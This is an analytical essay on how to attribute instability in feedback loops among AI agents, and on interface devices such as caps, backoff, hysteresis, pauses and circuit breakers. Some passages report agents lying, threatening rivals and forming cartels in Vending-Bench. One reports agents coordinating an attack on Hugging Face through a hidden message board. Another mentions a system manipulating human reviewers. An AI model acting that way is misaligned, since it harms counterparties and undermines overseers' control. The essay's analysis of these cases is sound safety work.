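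Experiments suggest that people ordinarily use norms in this way when they name a cause. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) discuss a story in which administrative assistants may take a receptionist's pens but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. There would have been no problem if either had left a pen, yet readers tended to agree that the professor had caused it, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, and to disagree that the assistant had. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful because it directs attention to the factor one ought to change.

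Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, separates two questions that the word "cause" tends to merge: whether a factor made a difference at all, and which of the relevant factors to single out. Both booksellers' rules made a difference regardless of anyone's norms, but singling out bordeebook depends on norms. The ordinary habit of singling out rule-breakers is also an unreliable guide to repairs. People tend to pick the factor that broke a norm when an outcome needs both factors, but Woodward reports that they tend to pick the one that did *not* when either would have been enough. If two reviewers were each strong enough to destabilize a draft and only one had exceeded its permitted strength, people might wrongly blame the one that had stayed within its limit.

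One could also assign blame by cost. Hitchcock and Knobe contrast their view with that of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed treating as the cause whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Equal percentage cuts to their multipliers would have cost the two booksellers different amounts. Profnath would have had to charge 21% less than its rival for a book it presumably owned, while bordeebook would have kept a markup of 0.17%, too little to pay for buying a copy elsewhere. A maximum price of a few hundred dollars would have cost either of them almost nothing. By this standard, both were careless not to set one, and the multipliers were not the main mistake.

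### A corrector that works until the third round of delay

When a loop has delay, attributing instability often depends on which combination of delay and correction strength the parties had agreed on. If the agent from the earlier example removes half of the error as it stood some rounds ago (α = 0.5), the loop is stable with a lag of up to two rounds and unstable with a lag of three or more. Each full swing is about half the size of the one before at a lag of two, and almost 40% larger at a lag of three.

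The corrector passes a sensible solo test, since it halves the error every round when its information is current. The connection test supports attributing the instability to the loop, because reducing the lag from 3 to 2 restores stability. The result of the replacement test depends on the specification. If α must be between 0.45 and 0.55, every permitted replacement is unstable at lag 3. If α can be anything from 0.1 to 1, a replacement with α = 0.3 would settle at lag 3, while one with α = 0.7 would be unstable even at lag 2. The objection about policies also applies here, since lowering α to 0.4 works as well as shortening the delay.

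An agreement that covers both numbers settles the matter:

| Agreed limits | Actual lag | Actual α | Who broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag up to 2, α up to 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | Whoever let the lag increase |
| Lag up to 2, α up to 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | The corrector's developer |
| Lag up to 5, α up to 0.28 | 3 | 0.5 | The corrector's developer |
| None | 3 | 0.5 | Nobody |

The first, third and last rows describe physically identical loops. The last row is probably the most common situation among AI agents today, because few developers can state their agent's gain or the longest delay it tolerates. In that situation, the reasonable criticism is that nobody set any limits.

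Some policies are at fault regardless of how the agents are connected. A corrector with a reversed sign enlarges the error even with fresh information, and one with α above 2 overshoots by more than the original error, so reducing the delay cannot stabilize either.

In this model, for any delay there is a correction weak enough to be stable. The corrector still isn't always to blame for instability, because a weaker correction lets a steady push from other agents build up a larger error. Its developer also can't choose a safe α without knowing the delay, which the person who runs the message queue is more likely to know.

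The best place to fix an instability may also not be where the fault lies. If an operator lets the lag rise from 2 to 3 in breach of an agreement, lowering α to 0.4 may be the fastest way to stop the oscillation, but that does not make the corrector's developer responsible for it.

### How different agents react to the same delay

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, May 2026) varied both the delay and the agents' policies in the same simulation experiment. In the simulation, 240 agents on a network of six communities repeatedly chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour gave the highest reward but carried the largest penalty if an institution punished it. The probability of punishment depended on how radical the whole population had been some steps earlier.

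Itkin tested three kinds of agent. *Fixed* agents chose at random with probabilities that never changed. *Reactive* agents applied a threshold to the latest signal and had no memory. *Learners* used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Itkin ran each combination of agent and delay 50 times, for 500 steps, and counted a run as a "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeded 40% at any time in its second half. The term overstates the behaviour, since the swings were large but bounded and the average share over the second half never exceeded 30%.

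| Delay (steps) | Runaways, fixed agents | Runaways, reactive agents | Runaways, learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents were stable in all 50 runs with no delay. In finer tests, 90% of runs were stable with a delay of two steps, but 62% ran away with a delay of three. Itkin explains that reactive agents turn radical at once when the alarm is low. They retreat when the delayed punishment arrives, the alarm falls, and the cycle repeats.

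The table shows an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Delay had no effect on the fixed agents and reactivity did no harm without delay, but together they destabilized almost every run. The runaways therefore can't be divided into a percentage due to delay and a percentage due to reactivity. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, compares this to building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not measure their contributions.

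Statistical methods can still produce percentages, but Lewontin warns that these describe the sample instead of the mechanism. If Itkin had tested only delays of 8, 14 and 20 steps, the reactive agents would have shown no effect of delay, and differences between policies would have seemed to explain nearly all the variation in stability. If the experiment had included only reactive agents, all of the difference between 0 and 8 steps would have come from delay. The ranking of the policies also depends on the delay. The learners did worst with no delay, when only about 42% of their runs were stable, and the reactive agents did worst at every other delay in the table.

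Replacing reactive agents with fixed ones, which ignore the alarm, changes the policy and opens the loop at the same time. Punishment does not influence fixed agents, so they cannot oscillate in response to it, but the institution would also fail to serve its purpose. The learners are a better comparison because they do respond to punishment.

However, the learners also complicate the connection test. They use the same learning rule at every delay, but a learner with 20 steps of delay ends up with a different policy from one with none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the experiment therefore measures the *total* effect of delay, including any effect it has by changing the agents. To measure the *direct* effect, one would train learners without delay, stop them from learning and then add the delay.

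The institution's policy also affects stability. At a delay of 15 steps, a sharper response to the alarm raised the share of runaway runs among learners from 16% to 64%. Itkin's simplified equation for the model shows why no single factor is enough to explain the instability. It has the same stability condition as the continuous correction rule, gain × delay < π/2, and the gain includes both the extra reward for radical behaviour and the sharpness of the institution's response. With one set of values from the paper, the longest stable delay is 0.47 time units, and halving the sharpness raises it to 0.88. At a delay of 0.6, one could therefore attribute the instability equally well to the institution's delay or to the sharpness of its response.

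Itkin names reactivity as the destabilizing ingredient but also writes that "the problem is the lag, not the learning". The paper advises institutions to work on reducing delay before they restrict how agents adapt. Delay may be easier to change, which would justify the advice, but the table does not show that delay is the more fundamental cause.

The experiment's learners are also much simpler than language-model agents. They distinguish only 36 situations and cannot communicate or plan. The percentages depend on the threshold for a runaway. At a delay of 20 steps, 100% of the reactive runs ran away with a threshold of 30%, but only 64% with a threshold of 50%. On a denser network, 27% of the reactive runs ran away even without delay, so coupling matters as well. Itkin attributes the learners' resilience to their memory of punishment, but they also acted at random 8% of the time and took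 in more information than the reactive agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Only the method of varying delay and policy together can be applied to language models, and nobody seems to have tried it with them on this scale.

### When changing the agents was enough

Some results from language-model agents suggest that the agents' policies caused the instability, because the group's behaviour changed a great deal while the way the agents were connected stayed the same. In the Beer Game, further training cut a supply chain's average cost by 40%. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server, newer models were much more likely to reach a truce.

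Anderson reports another example from Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

OpenAI similarly explains part of the incident in which its agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to one another. Such training would raise the loop gain by making each agent respond more strongly to its peers. But Anderson points out that agents probably found the group's hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so part of what looks like influence could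 be a tendency they shared from the start.

These findings are not equally strong. The Beer Game result comes closest to changing only the agent, since it compares one model before and after training in the same game. But a budget cap also cut the untrained model's average cost by 22% without changing its policy, so a developer could have improved the same supply chain by changing either the agent or the loop, as with the booksellers. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways, including speed, which affects delay. The Vending-Bench result concerns dishonest conduct rather than stability, and dishonest agents can form a very stable system, such as a cartel. OpenAI's explanation is a judgement about one incident, without a comparison group.

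Together, these results refute the idea that a group's behaviour depends only on how its members are connected. They would be evidence against blaming the loop only if the same agents remained unstable under a wide range of delays and couplings. A developer could test this by connecting a suspect agent to many partners. If it destabilizes nearly all of them, and they work well with one another, its policy is the natural thing to change.

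### Aviation's change of name

Aviation had a long dispute over whether to attribute instability to the pilot or to the loop formed by pilot and aircraft. A pilot trying to correct an aircraft's motion can make it swing up and down or from side to side because each correction comes at the wrong moment. Engineers used to call this "pilot-induced oscillation". The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), written by a committee of US experts at NASA's request, replaced the term with "aircraft-pilot coupling", partly to remove "the presumption of blame" and partly to include dangerous motions that do not oscillate. It kept the abbreviation PIO but used it for "pilot-*involved* oscillation".

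The committee also concluded that most severe events result from deficiencies in the design of the aircraft, especially its flight control system. One deficiency is a long lag between the pilot's command and the aircraft's response. Another arises in aircraft with electronic controls, where a control surface may be moving as fast as it can without the pilot feeling any resistance in the stick. The pilot then expects a larger response than the aircraft can deliver and commands even more.

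The committee's main example is a January 1960 flight of an early T-38 training jet. A small, fast oscillation began between the aircraft and an automatic stabilizing system while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the system off and took over. Within about one cycle, a new oscillation reached 5 g in each direction. It then grew to 8 g, close to what the aircraft could withstand, and ended when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

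When a pilot and an aircraft are caught in an oscillation, letting go of the stick opens the loop and stops the oscillation whichever part is defective, so the recovery doesn't prove that the pilot was the cause. Similarly, a developer who switches off one of two AI agents and sees the oscillation end has learned that the agent was in the loop, but not whether its policy was bad.

Solo tests were just as misleading, because an aircraft under its own control system is usually stable when no pilot intervenes. The National Research Council gives this as the reason accident reports often listed pilot error. With hindsight, analysts can often find a sequence of actions that would have prevented the accident, but the committee notes that pilots typically cannot work out and carry out such a sequence in the time they have. Similarly, it seems unfair to blame an AI agent for failing to compensate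 for a delay it could not detect.

The National Research Council committee still accepts "pilot error" as the proper term when a pilot's way of flying is wrong for the task. It also does not attribute to the loop any oscillations that a pilot produces deliberately by pumping the stick, since these do not depend on feedback from the aircraft.

The conclusion about aircraft design rests on expert judgement rather than a measured rate. Nobody was required to report these events, many aircraft in service recorded too little data to identify them, and pilots often blamed an oscillation on their own lack of skill. Incidents involving AI agents are easier to study, because a developer can keep complete logs and rerun an incident with one part changed.

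### People choose the delays

Attributing instability to the loop may seem to leave nobody responsible. Every developer may be able to show that her agent met its specification, and the loop itself cannot pay damages or learn from a mistake.

But people choose loop parameters, such as the reviewer's timer, how many agents may join a channel, how long messages wait in a queue and how many times a program may retry. If we trace instability to one of these parameters, we can also trace it to the person who set it, or who could have limited it and did not. In aviation, the new name shifted attention from the pilot to the people who designed and approved the aircraft.

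The committee traced some of the events to specific human decisions. Simulations and early analysis had sometimes shown that a new aircraft was susceptible, but managers or designers dismissed the finding because it involved manoeuvres they considered unlike real flying. In other cases, a later design change introduced the problem because nobody had fully assessed how it would affect the aircraft's interaction with the pilot. The National Research Council recommended that managers involve all the relevant disciplines in a structured effort to eliminate such problems, from early in a programme until the aircraft enters service.

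The National Research Council found that complying with the requirements of the time neither prevented these events nor ensured that anyone would recognize them. A specification for AI agents could be inadequate in the same way, and then some of the responsibility belongs to the people who wrote it.

Attribution is hardest when no one person sets the parameter. Suppose agents from different companies join a shared market, and each responds to the sum of the others' changes with a gain of 0.095. With eleven agents, disturbances shrink by 5% per round. With twelve, they grow by 4.5%. The twelfth agent's arrival triggers the instability, but it follows the same policy as the others, and removing any one of the twelve would restore stability. Blaming the newest agent would therefore be as arbitrary as blaming one of the booksellers on the arithmetic alone. The companies may not know how many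 other agents are present, but the market's operator does, and can refuse a twelfth agent or require all of them to make smaller responses.

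## Designing damping into the interfaces between agents

Developers who connect agents often cannot change the agents' policies, either because another company runs the agents or because nobody can tune a language model's responses precisely enough. They can usually change the interface between the agents, however. An interface can supply *damping*, which makes disturbances shrink over time, by limiting, delaying, filtering or refusing what passes through it. Each of these methods counters a particular kind of instability, and most can make another kind worse.

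| Device | Works against | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Overshoot under negative feedback | Slows a runaway without stopping it |
| Caps and budgets | Large swings and runaways | Block large corrections when the loop needs them |
| Backoff, jitter, retry budgets | Overload from retries | Waiting alone does not end an established overload |
| Dead zones, hysteresis | Endless small edits and switching | Small errors remain, and recovery is slow |
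| Suppression of unstable sources | Floods of repeated changes | Cuts off sources that were stable |
| Version checks | Corrections based on old information | Can reject every correction |
| Turn limits, locks, referral to a person | Loops with no resting point | Arbitrary outcomes and growing queues |
| Pauses | Fast escalation | Agents rush to act before the pause |

### Smoothing

An agent smooths its output by moving only a fraction w of the way from its current output to the one it intends. If the reviewer from the first example runs three times per draft, the loop gain is −1.5, so a draft 100 words too long leads to one 150 words too short, and then to one 225 words too long. If the writer instead moves only halfway to the intended length, then after a 900-word draft it aims for 650 words but writes 775, and the next two drafts have 806 and 798 words.

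With a loop gain of L, each round multiplies a disturbance by

1 − w × (1 − L)

For L = −1.5 and w = 0.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so the loop is stable. For L = 1.27, roughly the Amazon booksellers' loop gain, and w = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.027, so a disturbance still grows, but it doubles in 26 rounds instead of three. When L is above one, the multiplier exceeds one for every positive w, so smoothing only gives people more time to notice the growth.

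A developer who doesn't know the loop gain can choose a small w to guard against overshoot. At w = 0.1, the loop is stable for any L between −19 and 1, but the agent is slow and needs 22 rounds to complete 90% of its response to a lasting change.

Smoothing also adds lag, which can destabilize a loop that already has some. Suppose notes arrive two drafts late and the writer edits its current text. The loop is then stable at a correction strength of 0.55, because the ceiling is 0.618. If the reviewer starts smoothing its notes, so that each request moves only a fifth of the way from the previous one to the one it would otherwise make, the ceiling drops to about 0.525. At 0.55 the swings now grow, even though the reviewer changes its requests more gradually. Lowering the correction strength is safer because it adds no lag.

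### Caps and budgets

A cap limits the size of a swing but does not make the resting point stable. In the earlier example of late notes, a 50-word cap on revisions turned growing swings into a permanent cycle. Limiting the swings is often good enough. A maximum price of a few hundred dollars would have made the booksellers' runaway prices harmless, and a budget cap cut costs in the Beer Game.

A cap that moves with the quantity it limits is much weaker than a fixed one. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange rejects orders priced too far from the current market, a check called price banding (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). It catches mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. But if a band allows prices up to 10% below the last trade and moves with each trade, five trades can lower the price by 41%.

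Caps can also cause a runaway by restraining the agent that corrects errors. If other agents add 60 words to every draft and the writer may remove at most 50, the draft grows by at least 10 words per round without end. A less abrupt cap tightens as the system approaches a limit. Du and Chan describe safety filters that use *control barrier functions* to keep the system inside a safe region while changing each command as little as possible. For a draft with a limit of 1,100 words, such a filter might let each revision use at most half the remaining space, so a 1,000-word draft could grow to 1,050 and then 1,075. The filter has to predict the effect of each command, which is easy for a word count but hard for an email to a customer.

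For agents that work across company boundaries, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends hard limits on how often an agent acts, how many resources it uses in total and how often it calls tools. The paper acknowledges that choosing the thresholds is difficult. Limits on each agent also leave the number of agents unlimited. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. That is about 88 agents per person, so the same limit would be much stricter if it applied to each owner instead of each account.

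### Waiting before trying again

*Exponential backoff* means an agent doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt, for instance from one second to two and then four. *Jitter* is a random variation in the waiting time that keeps agents from retrying at the same time. In the earlier example, 100 agents lost their connections at once, and their simultaneous retries were enough to bring down the service. Backoff without jitter would only postpone that collapse, because agents that double the same waiting time still retry together.

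Waiting is less useful once an overload has set in. If a surge overloaded that service for several minutes, even agents with random waiting times would keep it overloaded afterwards. Each request would still lead to about 2.6 attempts on average, because waiting postpones attempts without reducing their number. A *retry budget*, which limits retries to a share of new requests, reduces the number of attempts, which is why a budget of 10% ended the overload in the earlier calculation. However, some requests then fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

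The service, or a gateway in front of it, should enforce these rules. If agents choose their own waiting times, an agent that never waits takes the capacity that the others leave free by waiting. The gateway also has to recognize a rephrased query as a retry, or language-model agents will exceed the retry budget by rewording their requests.

### Dead zones and hysteresis

A *dead zone* is a range of small errors that an agent ignores. If the reviewer accepts any draft between 780 and 820 words, the pair stops exchanging trivial edits. But if the reviewer runs four times per draft, each error doubles. An excess of 15 words still causes no reaction, while an excess of 30 becomes a shortfall of 60 and then an excess of 120. The dead zone protects this unstable pair only from small disturbances. In a stable pair, it leaves errors of up to 20 words uncorrected.

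Dead zones can also reduce the number of calls to a language model. Du and Chan describe a rule under which a system acts again only when its state has changed since the last action by more than a set fraction of the state's current size. With a fraction of 0.1 and an error of 100 at the last call, the next call comes when the error falls to about 91 or rises to about 111. The threshold shrinks with the error, so random variation can trigger calls close to the target. A fixed minimum threshold prevents this but leaves a small lasting error.

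An interface with *hysteresis* uses one threshold to start an action and another to stop it. Suppose 30 agents move to a backup service when the main one takes longer than two seconds to respond, and return as soon as it takes less. They may switch back and forth forever, because the main service speeds up when they leave and slows down when they return. If they return only when the response time is below one second, they may stay on the backup. But if their departure cuts the response time to 0.8 seconds, they all come back and the cycle continues. The gap between the thresholds must be wider than the change in response time that switching causes.

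### How route flap damping delayed recovery

Route flap damping, which makes internet routers temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, combines hysteresis with a memory of recent changes. The standard, Villamizar's *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998), was meant to prevent sustained oscillation without delaying the recovery of routes that were usually stable, but in practice it often delayed their recovery.

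Each router keeps a penalty score for every route it learns from a neighbour. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists the default settings on Cisco routers. A withdrawal of the route adds 1,000 points, a change to its details adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and starts again when it falls below 750. A route that is withdrawn three times at two-minute intervals reaches about 2,740 points and stays out of use for 28 minutes.

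That is a reasonable response to an unreliable route, but Mao and colleagues showed that a single failure could have the same effect. In their example, five networks connect to one another, and an outside network, X, reaches a destination through network 5. Network 1, which has the only direct link to that destination, withdraws its route once. The other four still have stored routes through each other, so network 5 switches to one of these, learns that it no longer works, and tries another. It announces each change to X. Within about a minute, X receives three new routes and then a withdrawal, which together add just under 2,500 points. X therefore ignores the route for at least 15 minutes, even if network 1 restores it immediately. Under the settings network operators recommended at the time, a single withdrawal followed by a new announcement could suppress a route for up to an hour.

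Every router in this example follows its rule correctly. The rule is meant to count failures but counts messages instead, and here one failure produced four messages. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, cited measurements in which one withdrawal caused 41 routing events a few networks away. It concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease" and advised operators not to use flap damping as manufacturers then implemented it. RIPE has since updated this advice.

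Pei, Massey and Zhang found that flap damping works as intended only when a route keeps failing. In their simulations, false suppression accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single failure. They also found that routers interfered with one another's timers. When one router starts using a route again, it sends updates that can lead other routers to penalize the route.

A similar rule for AI agents might mute any agent that changes its answer four times in a minute. This would stop an erratic agent but could also mute a careful one whose sources kept changing. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring the series of ever-worse routes that typically follows a failure, which removed the false suppression in every network they studied. Pei and colleagues proposed attaching the original cause to each update. If agents' messages included a label for the event that triggered them, an interface could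 likewise count events instead of messages.

### Rejecting old information

An interface can label every note with the draft it concerns and reject notes about earlier drafts. On its own, this check can block all corrections. In the earlier example with a delay of five drafts, every note is out of date when it arrives, so the interface would reject them all and the text would stay 100 words too long.

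The check works if the writer also waits for a note on its current draft before making another change. With a correction strength of 0.5, the error then halves every six rounds instead of swinging more and more widely. Because each correction now uses current information, the stability limit on correction strength rises from 0.285 to 2, and a strength of 1 would remove the whole error in one revision. The drawback is that the writer does nothing in five out of every six rounds.

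The writer can avoid the wait by keeping a record of its changes, as the better Beer Game players kept track of beer already on order. If a note asks for a 50-word cut to the first draft and the writer has since cut 50 words, it doesn't need to cut any more. Either way, the label has to show how old the information is. A timestamp on the message may not show this, because a note written today about last week's draft carries today's date.

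### Turn limits, locks and referral to a person

A turn limit stops an exchange after a fixed number of messages, even if the instructions don't specify when the work is done. But the stopping point can be arbitrary. With the two editors whose length limits are incompatible, the final text follows the limit of whichever editor has the last turn. A turn limit therefore needs a rule for what happens when it is reached, such as restoring the original text and asking the owner.

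A *lock* lets only one agent at a time change a shared resource, so agents cannot overwrite each other's unfinished work. It doesn't reconcile their goals, so the two editors would take turns undoing each other's edits. Taking turns can also make disturbances grow faster. In the earlier network of three agents, disturbances grow by 20% per round when all act at once. If a lock makes the agents act one after another, disturbances grow by about 45% per round, because agents now react to responses made earlier in the same round.

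Locks also need an expiry time, or an agent that crashes while holding a lock will block the other agents. If the expiry time is too short, a slow agent may still be working when the next one gets access.

Referring a conflict to a person can settle it even when the agents' instructions allow no stable outcome, because the person can change the instructions. But people are slow, and agents can refer conflicts faster than people can review them. If a reviewer handles 30 cases per hour and agents refer 40, the backlog reaches 80 cases after an eight-hour day, and a new case has to wait nearly three hours. The agents should stop the disputed work in the meantime, or the decision will concern a situation that no longer exists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes safeguards for markets of AI agents, warns that there could be too many interactions for people to check, and that a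 highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

A pause temporarily opens the loop, giving whatever was escalating time to subside. It is most useful when agents act faster than people can intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that feedback loops drive wars, ecological disasters and flash crashes, and that flash crashes stand out for their speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI agents negotiating with one another at high speed.

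On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. The fall began in the market for S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price follows that share index. A large investor's program was selling these contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other trading programs bought some of them and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program could sell faster.

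*Stop orders* added more positive feedback. These are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Duffy, then executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told a US Senate subcommittee that in the final second, sellers pushed the price from just under 1,070 points to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. He said that sale triggered others, and the price fell to 1,056, which was the trigger level for more stop orders.

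At that point an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic, which triggers when stop orders would move this price by more than six points, paused trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them and did not accept orders to trade at whatever price was available. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price rose to 1,097.

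The official US report treats this as a demonstration that a pause can work. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the section in which US regulators explain that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. The fall ended exactly when the pause began, which supports their explanation. However, this was a single event, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Duffy also had an interest in presenting his exchange's safeguard as a success.

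The same afternoon showed how a pause can fail. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, but other exchanges did not. Duffy believes that orders then moved to those exchanges, where fewer buyers were waiting. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent almost two minutes after New York had acted. A pause on one message channel between AI agents could fail in the same way if the agents can also reach each other through a shared file.

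The other failure came from trading firms pausing independently. US regulators found that many had their own rules for withdrawing from the market. One firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but when many withdraw at once, too few buyers are left to slow the fall. Similarly, a safety rule that makes each AI agent in a team stop when it detects trouble could remove the verifiers just when the other agents need correcting.

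A pause that rejects requests instead of holding them can even start an overload. Suppose the healthy service in the retry example rejects every request for one second. The 80 rejected agents try again a second later, along with 80 new ones. These 160 attempts exceed the limit of 100, and the service collapses.

### China's circuit breaker

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measure crosses a threshold. On January 1, 2016, China introduced one for its whole stock market. If the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading would stop for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7.

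| Date | Fell 5% | Trading resumed | Fell 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| January 7 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one. Analysts and investors thought the thresholds were too low and too close together.

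One explanation is the *magnet effect*. As the index approaches the threshold, people who would otherwise have waited sell at once because they fear the halt will stop them selling later. Their sales bring the halt closer. Suppose each 1% fall normally prompts enough selling to cause a further 0.6% fall, which is a loop gain of 0.6. A 1% shock then grows to a total fall of 2.5%. If the prospect of a halt raises the gain to 0.9, the same shock grows to a total fall of 10%.

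In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second trading records for Chinese index futures. As the index neared the threshold, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. Demand for immediate trades also rose, but the supply of standing offers to meet it did not change significantly. They found no significant link between the size of the fall and the chance of a jump in a comparison period with a similarly large index move but no circuit breaker.

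This is fairly good evidence that people hurried to trade before the halt, but it doesn't show that the circuit breaker caused the whole fall. Jian and colleagues found no increase near the threshold in either ordinary volatility or the chance that the next price movement would be downward. Their evidence also comes from only four days, and they note that studies of other markets disagree about whether the magnet effect exists. Kim, Suardi and Zhao are more critical in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, finding that the halts failed to stabilize the market, contributed to volatility and made prices slower to absorb new information.

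The Chinese rule gave traders more reason to rush than Stop Logic did. A trader who fails to sell before a five-second pause loses little, but one who fails to sell before a halt for the rest of the day may be stuck with the shares overnight. The Chinese thresholds were also at fixed, public distances from the previous close, so everybody could see a halt coming. AI agents could learn to anticipate a halt too, and copies of one model might all decide to act at the same moment, but short pauses give them less reason to rush to act before trading stops.

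A threshold can also be too high to help. The US market had its own circuit breakers during the Flash Crash, but the main share index fell by slightly less than 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading.

### Guarantees that need no knowledge of the other agents

Most of these devices must suit the loop they protect, which is difficult if strangers' agents can join it. An alternative is to set a condition that each agent must meet on its own, chosen so that any combination of compliant agents is stable. The interface can check this condition at each *port*, the point where an agent connects.

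One such condition is a limit on gain. Suppose two sellers trade through a platform with a reference price of $20. Under the platform's rule, a seller's price may differ from $20 by at most 0.9 times the rival's difference, plus $1 for reasons of its own. If x is the largest difference that can last, then

x ≤ 0.9 × (0.9x + 1) + 1

so x is at most $10. Two programs like the booksellers' would stop at $30, whatever multipliers their owners had chosen. This is the small-gain theorem with the platform, instead of the developers, ensuring that its condition holds.

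The rule depends on the platform being able to measure inputs and outputs on comparable scales, and on all influence passing through the ports. The limit also has to shrink as more agents join, unless the platform shows each agent only the average of the others. In either case, useful information fades along with the errors. After passing through ten ports with a gain limit of 0.9, a genuine alarm keeps at most 35% of its original strength.

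*Passivity* limits energy instead of gain. A passive component, such as a spring or shock absorber, cannot put out more energy than it stored at the start plus what it has taken in since. In mechanics, power is force times speed, so a component's energy intake is the sum of that product over time. If two passive components oppose each other's motion, energy can only move between them or drain away, so a disturbance cannot keep growing however strongly they respond. Zames's 1966 paper, which contains the small-gain theorem, also gives a stability condition of this type.

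For the writer and reviewer, we can treat the excess length as speed and the requested cut as force. Their product is positive whenever the request is in the right direction, so a reviewer with up-to-date information is passive at any correction strength. The pair would also be stable at any strength if the writer adjusted the text continuously. With separate revisions, stability is not guaranteed because a single large step can overshoot.

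Delay also destroys passivity. If a component repeats its input one round late, inputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1 produce outputs of 0, 1, −1 and 1. The products of input and output are 0, −1, −1 and −1, so from the second round on the component gives out one unit of energy per round and can continue to do so indefinitely. Engineers who operate robots remotely solve this by sending a combination of force and speed over the link, which makes a link with a constant delay passive again.

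An interface can enforce passivity by tracking the energy that enters and leaves through a port and blocking any output that would release more than remains. For a draft, the squared error in its length can serve as energy. In the example where notes arrive five drafts late, the gate would block every change that took the text below 700 or above 900 words. The length would keep swinging within that range, because the gate stops the swings from growing but does not remove energy. The interface also needs the target length to calculate the error. It is unclear what could serve as energy in a negotiation or an argument between language models.

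Limits at the ports are useful for language models because they bound the models' responses from outside. Du and Chan point out that the models themselves lack the bounds that proofs about learning controllers usually assume. Another solution is to keep the model out of the fast part of the loop. In Du and Chan's survey, guarantees weaken as the model's control becomes more direct. RT-2, which controls a robot's movements directly, has essentially no formal guarantee. LLM4PLC, which generates code for industrial controllers, can offer proofs because engineers verify the code before it runs. Similarly, a language model could propose a pricing rule once a day, and a simple program could apply it after the developer checks the rule's gain.

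### Proposals for agent protocols and markets

Few of these devices have been tested with language-model agents, though the Beer Game's budget cap has. Retry budgets worked on a real language-model server, but with scripted clients. The limits on verifier strength are supported mainly by simulations and by debates in which code set the correction. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 for whole markets of agents remain untested.

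The most detailed of them, *Distributional AGI Safety*, calls for circuit breakers that act in stages. Warning signs would include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, and new tools appearing at an unusual rate. The system would first raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for the agents or the part of the market involved. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Starting with small measures is sensible after China's experience, since agents have less reason to rush to act before a threshold is reached if the next stage is only a slower connection. But if agents can see several thresholds, they could rush before each one.

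*Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial transactions. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a tenth of a cent per request, those requests would have cost $2,400, while 117 requests would have cost about 12 cents. The tax reduces the loop gain only if agents or their owners care about the expense, and it applies to warnings as well as spam. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that such taxes have risks and downsides.

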